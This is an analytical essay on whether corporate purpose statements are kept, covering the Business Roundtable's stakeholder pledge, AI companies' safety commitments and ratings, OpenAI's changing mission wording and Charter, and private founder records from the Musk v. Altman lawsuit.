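The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, had held since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. Its new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation committed the signatories to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. These groups and shareholders are together called stakeholders. Apple, Walmart and Exxon Mobil were among the signatories. Fortune (2021) reported that Reuters had described the statement as "a bombshell",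 while the economist Luigi Zingales thought it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

Boards of directors normally approve a company's major decisions, so a board ought to have approved a real change of purpose. For *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2020) asked companies that had signed the Roundtable's statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board had not. The Roundtable's president and the Society for Corporate Governance both disputed what the scholars inferred from this. Most of the companies never answered, and a chief executive arguably needs no board vote to endorse something the company already does.

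For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita then read more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed. They reasoned that the companies would have changed something within two years if the statement was a real commitment, and would have carried on as usual if it was public relations.

They found very little change. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines, which set out what the board is for, kept an explicit commitment to put shareholders first. Only one company's bylaws made any relevant mention of stakeholders. Directors still received much of their pay in stock, and no company tied any of their pay to how employees or communities fared. Most companies didn't mention the statement in the proxy documents they sent to shareholders before the annual vote.

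The most telling documents concern 26 companies whose shareholders filed proposals asking how the company would act on the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most told either the securities regulator or their shareholders that signing did not require any changes, and none accepted that it did. Meanwhile, the Roundtable was telling the public that its members had overturned two decades of policy. Brunsson described this kind of inconsistency between audiences in Swedish local government.

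An innocent explanation, however, is that a company has a legal reason to say it has already done what a proposal asks, because it can then ask the regulator to let it leave the proposal off the ballot. Guidelines and bylaws are also poor evidence of how a company treats people, since it can raise wages without amending either.

Takeovers are closer to a conflict case, because the leaders of a company being bought can bargain for its shareholders, its staff or themselves. In *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of Covid* (2023), Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 acquisitions worth over $1 billion each. The leaders obtained large gains for shareholders and often benefits for themselves, but mostly got no protection for employees who might lose their jobs. The sample wasn't limited to companies that had signed the statement, so the results are better evidence of how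 American executives behave in general than of whether the signatories broke their word.

### Signatories and similar companies

The signatories may have changed nothing because they already treated everyone well. To test this defence, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the penalties that 141 signatories and 3,961 other public companies received for breaking federal law in 2018, the year before the statement, and 2020, the year after it.

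Signatories are unusually large, so a plain comparison would have been unfair. The two accounting professors weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in market value, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects. Companies much like a signatory counted far more than small ones. The professors also adjusted for differences between industries.

Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have received at least one penalty in a year. The paper gives this gap and the average across both groups. Because the two groups have equal weight in that average, one can work out roughly how often each broke the law:

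| Type of violation | Average of both groups | Gap | Signatories, about | Peers, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 54.3% | 21.2 points | 65% | 44% |
| Labour | 37.8% | 14.3 points | 45% | 31% |
| Environmental | 19.7% | 10.8 points | 25% | 14% |

The gap did not shrink after the companies signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got the same result when they compared the two years before the statement with the two years after, which reduces the effect of the pandemic. Signatories also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies than their peers. They were not more profitable, so they had not obviously sacrificed other groups for shareholders. Yet commercial rating agencies scored them as more considerate of stakeholders. The professors think this is because the agencies reward companies for disclosing a lot rather than for behaving well.

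These results have limits. A company with hundreds of workplaces has more chances to break a safety rule than one with ten, and matching companies on market value doesn't fully correct for this, although matching on number of employees gave a similar result. Inspectors may also watch famous companies more closely. Most of the penalties were small, with a median below $10,000 for workplace safety. The signatories' promise to "deliver value" to workers and communities is also so vague that a violation such as a missing guard rail hardly breaks it.

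The comparison is still hard to reconcile with the claim that these companies were already model employers in 2019. It does not explain why their chief executives signed. An executive whose company has a poor record has more to gain from a flattering statement, but may also have more reason to want to do better. The lack of improvement counts against the idea that they signed because they wanted to do better, at least for the first two years.

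Some critics worried that chief executives would use the statement to benefit themselves under the guise of protecting stakeholders, as Dammann and Lawrence (2024) explain in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. An executive who answers to everybody can always justify disappointing one group by pointing to another. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* offers some support for this worry. It found that executive pay at the signatories' companies rose significantly in the years after the statement, while there was very little evidence of gains for other stakeholders. Niebuhr would have noticed that the signatories offered to share benefits with stakeholders but did not offer them a vote.

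### AI companies' promises to the White House

AI companies have made more specific promises than the Roundtable did. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included letting experts test their models for dangers before release, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

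In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on detailed criteria for each commitment, giving credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54% in the published version (52% in earlier drafts). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

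A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights, not that the weights are unprotected. A company might reasonably keep some details of its security from attackers. But it can say that an outside auditor has checked its defences without explaining how they work, so complete silence is still a failure to account for a public promise.

There is also some dispute about what the companies promised. Where the 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market. A company that never built such a model could argue that it owed the public much less. If that is right, a low score might not reflect a broken promise.

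High scores should be read just as carefully. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, and a company with a large communications department can disclose a great deal. The rating agencies that admired the Roundtable's signatories seem to have mistaken disclosure for good conduct.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a report card on AI companies about twice a year. The institute collects evidence about each company, and outside experts use it to assign letter grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as current in December, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, though the panel also criticised its "questionable military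 engagements".

Anthropic came first in the Summer 2025 edition of this index with only a C+. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry was again failing to deal with "existential" threats, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

A bad grade for existential safety usually reflects a disagreement about standards more than a broken promise. No company has promised the institute a plan that would satisfy its experts, and nobody has shown what a sufficient plan would look like. A company that thinks extinction is very unlikely could reject the whole category. This defence is weaker for companies whose leaders have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, because the experts are judging them on a danger their own leaders described.

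Evidence that a company has withdrawn a promise is more useful to an accuser than a low grade, because it compares the company with its own earlier standard. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review published that July, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The quietness matters as much as the retreat, because a company that thinks a rule was mistaken can explain why and let people judge the explanation.

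OpenAI came first in the White House study and Anthropic in the index, which shows how much a ranking depends on what the judges count. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected evidence on each company's legal structure, so a company can look better because of that structure, whether or not it changes what the company does.

### Whether legal structure changes conduct

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make very similar claims about their missions but have different legal structures. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm, which capped investors' profits before it took that form.

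Lévesque concludes that Anthropic and the early OpenAI did not put their missions ahead of money more often than Google did, which suggests that structure made little difference. She finds that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She blames the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising money from people who expect a return. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

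Her comparison has no numerical scoring rule. She compares each company's structure with its conduct and judges which interest the company put first, so the result depends on which decisions she examines and how she reads them. The claim that companies usually put financial interest first is much easier to defend than the claim that they always do, since one costly refusal would disprove the latter. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models is an obvious candidate for such a refusal.

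Three companies are also too few to show that structure has no effect. They compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, and such strong competition could hide a modest benefit from a better structure. OpenAI is the most useful case because one can compare the company before and after its structure changed, although it also grew enormously over that period.

The significance of a bad verdict from Lévesque also depends on what each company promised. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit arm in 2019, it announced that investors and employees had to sign agreements putting its charter first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. Choosing profit over the mission would have broken that promise. A public benefit corporation generally has to balance profit and mission, and a director who chose profit in nine cases out of ten could say that he had weighed the public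 good each time. Her finding is therefore strong evidence that mission claims constrain the companies very little, but it is evidence of a broken promise mainly for the earlier OpenAI.

### Amoral drift

A company can also end up putting profit first even if everyone in it was sincere. In the 2017 paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Zingales, who dismissed the Roundtable's statement as marketing, and the economist Oliver Hart explained how this happens and called the process "amoral drift".

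Their argument starts with shareholders who care about more than money. In an invented example, a chemical company pays to treat its waste, and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to increase profits by dumping the waste in a river offers $105 a share. One investor owns 100 shares and would gain $500 by selling. She would be willing to give up $2,000 to keep the river clean, so she would refuse the offer if the decision were hers alone.

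But the company has many thousands of shareholders, and she puts the chance that her shares will decide the outcome at one in a thousand. Refusing would cost her $500, while the expected benefit to the river is worth $2 to her, a thousandth of $2,000, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder gets the company even if all of them would have voted to keep the river clean.

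Directors who foresee a takeover may start dumping the waste themselves to keep their jobs, because dumping raises the share price and leaves less for a bidder to gain. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares, so they may do this even when there is no bidder. The company may therefore pollute the river even though nobody lied about caring for it.

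Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants her company to stay clean can write that aim into its charter, keep shares with extra votes, or set up a board that shareholders can't easily replace. Anthropic has done versions of all three, and because its founders hold a voting majority, a bidder can't take over the company without their agreement.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that these protections guard against the wrong people. AI companies depend on scarce researchers, whom they pay partly in shares, and on large technology firms that supply money and computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they can seriously harm the company by leaving and they profit when it grows. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No ordinary shareholder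 could overrule the board, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors, including Microsoft, brought Altman back four days later (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The chapter treats this as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its mission. That is plausible, but even employees who owned shares may have had reasons other than the share price, such as loyalty to Altman or anger that the board had explained so little.

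### Telling drift from hypocrisy

Amoral drift is a detailed version of one of the four readings, in which pressure overrides a sincere aim. It predicts much the same decisions as hypocrisy, so a list of profitable decisions can't show which of the two explains them.

Timing can distinguish drift from hypocrisy. A drifting company starts out close to its promise and moves away as pressure grows, whereas a hypocritical company may already be far from its promise when making it. The Roundtable's signatories don't fit the drift pattern well, because they already had more violations than their peers in data that begin before they signed. They may have drifted earlier, but in that case their chief executives made the promise when their companies were already falling short of it.

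This is harder to apply to AI companies. The White House study gives each company one score, for a single point in time. The AI Safety Index comes out regularly, so it could show a trend, but only if the institute keeps its criteria and panel fairly constant.

One can also compare companies that face different amounts of pressure. Google's founders control its parent company, so fear of a takeover can't explain why Google would put profit first. If Lévesque is right that Google behaves like the others, either the pressure comes from elsewhere, such as competitors and staff, or its leaders would put profit first under little pressure.

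How leaders respond to the pressure is even better evidence. Leaders who are being pushed away from an aim they care about have reason to make binding commitments early, tell outsiders what is happening, and support rules that would also restrain their rivals, while leaders who only want the credit have reason to avoid all of this. Lobbying records could help if they showed which rules a company supported in private. The signatories spent more on lobbying, but the total doesn't show what they asked for.

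A company that drifts from its mission without meaning to deceive anyone can still become hypocritical, because drift explains its decisions but doesn't explain why it keeps making the same public claims. If it gives in to pressure and admits this, it has failed but is not a hypocrite. It becomes one by Isserow and Klein's definition, which requires no particular motive, if it gives in and keeps the same sentence about humanity on its website.

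Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a chance to watch for drift. Lévesque expects AI companies to have even less incentive to put mission above profit as they go public, although securities law will also make them disclose more, and shareholders will be able to press them on their promises. If she is right and the cause is drift, Anthropic should make more concessions to profit after the listing than it made in similar cases before, whereas the listing should make little difference if its mission was mainly for show. Competition is also intensifying, so a fair test would need to compare Anthropic with a rival that faced the same competition but did not go public at the same time.

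## OpenAI's mission statement and its changes since 2015

OpenAI has described its mission in announcements, legal filings and tax returns since 2015, so anyone can check which words it has added or dropped and judge whether it has drifted from its original mission.

### The founding documents

OpenAI became a legal entity on 8 December 2015, and it later sent its certificate of incorporation to the state of California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate gives OpenAI's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it contains nothing about safety. In it, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning to let anyone use and copy it, and declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

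Three days later, OpenAI (2015) announced itself to the public. It aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders hoped to build an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Niebuhr thought no powerful group could reliably do this.

The 2015 announcement now on OpenAI's website differs slightly from the original. It says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the text on the day of the announcement, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. Someone therefore removed "safely" at an unknown date, though the page still bears its 2015 date. The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward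 phrase. Anyone trying to hide the company's past would more likely have started with the sentences about self-interest and financial return, which are still there.

OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016 and received it two months later. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", that it expected no joint ventures with for-profit companies, and that it intended to make its research freely available. All this changed within a few years. A lawyer who advises nonprofits told reporters that such changes are acceptable if the organisation reports them, as OpenAI had done. In Pettit's terms, OpenAI had stated an intention rather than made a promise, so it could still say it had changed its mind.

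### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a one-page statement of its principles for pursuing its mission. The mission was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That sentence doesn't include the word "safely", but in the next one OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself and will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so.

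OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. It expected to need a lot of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. The most specific commitment in any of its statements of principles was its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI first.

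### Six versions in the tax returns

The IRS asks American charities to describe their mission briefly in each annual return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024 and notes that they have legal weight, because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. The main changes were these:

| Tax year | Aim | Safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
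|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", and share plans openly | Help the world build safe AI | Included |
| 2018–19 | The same, without sharing plans openly | Unchanged | Included |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | Unchanged | Included |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself | Included |
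| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" added to the 2021 wording | Included |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Not mentioned | Dropped |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the last change and wrote about it in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. Gioino (2026) then reported it for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Her headline count is one too high, because there were six versions and therefore five changes. She also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but OpenAI added the word only in 2022. Every earlier mission line referred to safe AI technology, however, so the 2024 line was the first that didn't mention safety.

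OpenAI also replaced its aim of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" with the weaker aim of benefiting "all of humanity". If a few thousand people took nearly all the gains from AI and everyone else got a little, AI would still have benefited all of humanity, though far from evenly.

OpenAI's claim to be unconstrained by a need for financial return had been doubtful for years before OpenAI removed it. In 2019 it set up its capped-profit arm to attract investors, because it expected to need billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still includes the claim. Altman signed the return in November 2024, the month after OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new investment that, as Gioino explains, would turn into debt unless the company restructured.

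The tax return covers only the nonprofit, which got nearly all of its $5.4 million revenue that year from contributions, and OpenAI could cite this in its defense. But in the same return, OpenAI told the IRS that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, which included freedom from the need to generate a financial return. Deleting that phrase therefore made the mission statement more accurate, and OpenAI deserves more criticism for keeping it for years than for deleting it.

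### The restructuring and the 2026 principles

While negotiating its restructuring with state officials in 2025, OpenAI stressed that its mission had never changed. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote the same month that the mission "remains the same". The mission had kept the wording of the Charter, which OpenAI had also put into its articles of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest by critics of the restructuring. But that wording doesn't date from the founding, since neither the 2015 announcement nor the original certificate contains the term AGI. OpenAI had a legal reason to stress continuity, because a charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose.

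The restructuring also produced a much stronger safety commitment than the word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), directors of the new company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Gioino quotes Ebrahim's objection that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. The agreement partly answers this objection, but directors still have to decide what benefits humanity, and they could conclude in good faith that releasing a risky model early would do so.

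On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the Charter's mission sentence and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman writes that OpenAI must "make safe systems" and should err on the side of caution when uncertain. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He leaves out the Charter's most demanding promise, which was to assist a rival. Under adaptability, he promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't mention the Charter or explain the omission.

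The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the list as also serving to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman's text provides some evidence for this, since he attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity. But the purchases are poor evidence for or against that belief, because a company that wanted to dominate the market would buy the same computers, and one that believed in universal prosperity might too.

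### The promise to assist a rival

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

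This is a promise in Pettit's sense, and keeping it would require OpenAI to give up the largest prize in its industry to somebody else. But the 2018 wording leaves most of the decision to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide which projects are value-aligned or to estimate their chances of success, and the wording describes only what a typical triggering condition "might be".

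The words "before we do" create another difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI thinks it and Anthropic each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic meets the typical trigger, but OpenAI can still believe that it will get there first and keep competing. The promise works best when one project is far ahead, but a dangerous race is most likely when two or more are level. OpenAI would also have to admit that it was losing, which is unpleasant for any group.

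Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay whose author thinks that Anthropic already qualifies and that OpenAI should give up the race. Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index is some evidence that it meets the safety part of the condition. Its chance of building AGI within two years is a matter of judgment, but an estimate above one half is no longer far-fetched. It is much harder to show that Anthropic will build AGI before OpenAI does. So one can reasonably argue that the condition is close to being met, but not that OpenAI has clearly broken its commitment.

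OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. No merger followed, and the board isn't known to have invoked the Charter.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, writes that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", but she infers this from the promise's absence from the April principles. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that "five core principles", the ones on Altman's list, guide its work, but the Charter was still on its website late that month. Not For Private Gain had already listed the promise's fate under the 2025 restructuring plans as "Unknown". OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it still considers itself bound by the promise.

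This uncertainty matters because OpenAI has used the promise to reassure people. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in 2023, named three features of the company's structure that gave it better incentives: the promise to assist others, the cap on investors' returns, and a governing nonprofit that could override for-profit interests. The nonprofit still appoints the board, but OpenAI has since abolished the cap and left the promise out of its latest principles.

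### Words that fit almost any conduct

Every version of the mission that OpenAI has given the IRS includes the words "benefit" and "humanity", and it would be hard to show that the company had failed to live up to either. Over the same period, OpenAI gave up its open sharing of plans, its intention to stay out of commercial products and its freedom from financial return, all of which outsiders could check.

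The word "benefit" leaves open who has to gain and compared with what. For example, a product might make a million people $100,000 richer and a hundred million people $500 poorer. The gains total $100 billion and the losses $50 billion, so humanity as a whole is $50 billion better off, although the losers outnumber the winners by a hundred to one. The company could say the product benefits humanity, and a critic could object that it plainly doesn't benefit *all* of humanity. The company could answer that the losers will gain in the long run, which nobody can check for decades.

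OpenAI's history shows how many different decisions its mission allows. In 2016 it gave the mission as its reason for publishing research freely, and in 2018 as its reason for expecting to publish less. It told the IRS that it had no plans for commercial products, and its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois later told the Associated Press that developing products was the best way to accomplish the mission. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared the consequences. Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". Any of these decisions may have been right when OpenAI made it. But since the mission supports both publishing and withholding, and both selling and not selling, it can't explain why OpenAI chose one over the other.

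Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that OpenAI should define in the new company's charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. An early page on OpenAI's website, which the company later replaced, came closer to doing this. OpenAI wrote there that it would not keep information private "for private benefit", though it might for safety. If a leaked memo had shown the company withholding research to protect its sales, everyone could have agreed that it had broken its word.

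A mission that OpenAI could break would name an action, a deadline and a judge. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release a new frontier model until an evaluator it doesn't pay has tested the model for 30 days and published the results. It could promise to reserve a fifth of its computing power for people who use its products for free. It could also revise its promise to assist a rival. Three named forecasting groups would estimate each company's chances of building AGI, and OpenAI would have to stop training larger models within 60 days if two of the groups gave a qualifying rival a better chance than OpenAI and put that chance above 50%.

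Such rules would have drawbacks, since the forecasters could be wrong. If OpenAI had written a rule in 2019 against releasing anything as powerful as GPT-2, the rule would have looked silly by 2021. Altman's case for adaptability is reasonable to that extent. But a company can have precise rules and still change them, as long as it announces each change and gives its reasons, preferably with the consent of somebody outside the company.

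### Motives for the changes

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". She also notes that OpenAI still says online that its mission requires progress in "capability, safety, and positive impact" together. Ebrahim reads the changes as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety.

The most mundane explanation for the mission statement in the 2024 tax return is that somebody shortened it. The IRS asks for a brief description, and the new line is the mission sentence that OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018. The section on the year's work in OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still refers to the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity", so OpenAI did not remove the word from the whole document. On the other hand, the longer version had been brief enough for eight years,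 and Altman signed the new one three weeks after the restructuring. An honest company might well have made the same edit then, to match its tax return to its new legal documents. The loss of "safely" should therefore change an observer's opinion of OpenAI only slightly.

If OpenAI's leaders were deliberately deceiving people, they had little reason to delete the claim about financial return, because it flattered the company. Keeping it until late 2024 fits deception better, but staff may also have just copied the previous year's form. The wording doesn't show which explanation is right, and private records from the founders' years are more useful for deciding.

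OpenAI's insistence that its mission has been constant since 2015 is consistent with self-deception, because people who revise their aims gradually often come to believe they have always held the current ones. But lawyers who needed to show continuity would write much the same letter without believing it, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

The reading in which pressure overrode a sincere aim best explains the order of events. OpenAI gave up freedoms it could no longer keep, and it said openly that it needed billions of dollars. But one would expect leaders in this position to regret what they had given up, and OpenAI has mostly described the changes as better ways of pursuing the same goal. If its interests and the public's overlap, as Bourgeois's defence of its products implies, it had nothing to regret. Hundreds of millions of people benefit from using ChatGPT without paying, though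 they also help OpenAI compete.

Brevity and overlap do not explain well why the April principles omit the promise to assist a rival. The principles are well over a thousand words long, so they had room for a sentence about it, and stepping aside is a case where the mission and the company's interest could conflict. OpenAI may have good reasons for abandoning the promise. For example, a merger of leading AI companies could concentrate power, which Altman says he wants to avoid. But the company has not given this or any other reason, though it could settle the matter by saying whether the promise still holds.

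## Musk v. Altman: private records as evidence of motive

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He later sued it, and the case made the founders' emails, texts and personal notes public. Outsiders rarely get to read what founders told each other about money and principle before their company was rich.

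### The claims and the defence

Musk brought his federal case in August 2024. He said he had donated to OpenAI on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman had reassured him about this while secretly planning a for-profit company. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of helping. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wanted the judge to undo the for-profit conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and direct any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk would have received none of the more than $130 billion he sought, but his own AI company, xAI, would have faced a much weaker competitor.

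OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported. They also said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and was suing to damage a rival.

Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors usually can't sue a charity for changing course unless it lied to them to get the money. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, and in January 2026 she sent the case to trial. In that ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she wrote that Brockman's notes could suggest an intention to deceive. She did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial.

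### What the court decided

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. The claims against Microsoft failed along with those against OpenAI.

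Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered or should have discovered the alleged wrong, so his suit was on time only if he had no reason to know of it before August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors thought he was aware of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. According to The Decoder, they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had misused Musk's donations, broken a promise to him or lied. The verdict doesn't show whether his co-founders had been honest with him in 2017.

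Both sides have since claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's website says the jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they did it. He announced an appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

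### Musk's own proposals

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before it existed. In a November 2015 email published by OpenAI (2024), he told Altman that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. By the summer of 2017, the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Brockman's notes from July record Musk saying that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

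In September Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who acted as his go-between with the other founders, told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly immovable about owning 50% to 60% of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

OpenAI describes Musk's proposal as a demand for absolute control, but its summary leaves out the end of Musk's sentence, where he says that his control "will change quickly". Musk proposed to appoint four of the seven directors, with the other founders holding the remaining three seats. His share would have fallen to a quarter if the board grew to 16, as he thought it probably would. His colleagues doubted that he would give up control, and he would have had a majority in the crucial early period. Still, the plan he wrote down was less extreme than OpenAI's description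 of it.

When the negotiations failed, Musk told the others to continue as a nonprofit or "go do something on your own", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment. Within a few months he proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, which had a duty to make money for its shareholders. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

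These proposals make it hard to believe that Musk objected to profit on principle. They weaken his claim that the nonprofit form was a condition of his gifts, but they don't refute his claim that his colleagues misled him. Someone can be willing to join a for-profit company and still be wronged if others promise him a nonprofit and then build the company without him.

Musk also has a clear interest as a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI separately for stealing trade secrets, and a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* describes another case, an antitrust suit by SpaceXAI. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is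 at stake". He may have been sincere, but by OpenAI's account he started xAI, a competing business, the following month.

### Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private notes, which they called a diary. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the other founders' ability to choose.

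The most disputed entry dates from 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were running a "b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". "It" referred to that statement of commitment, but The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission a lie.

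OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes more of the entry. In the next lines, Brockman drafts something more honest to tell Musk, that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. OpenAI says that "committed" referred to a specific offer, under which Musk would get two more board seats and the others would agree not to quit for a time, and that they never accepted it.

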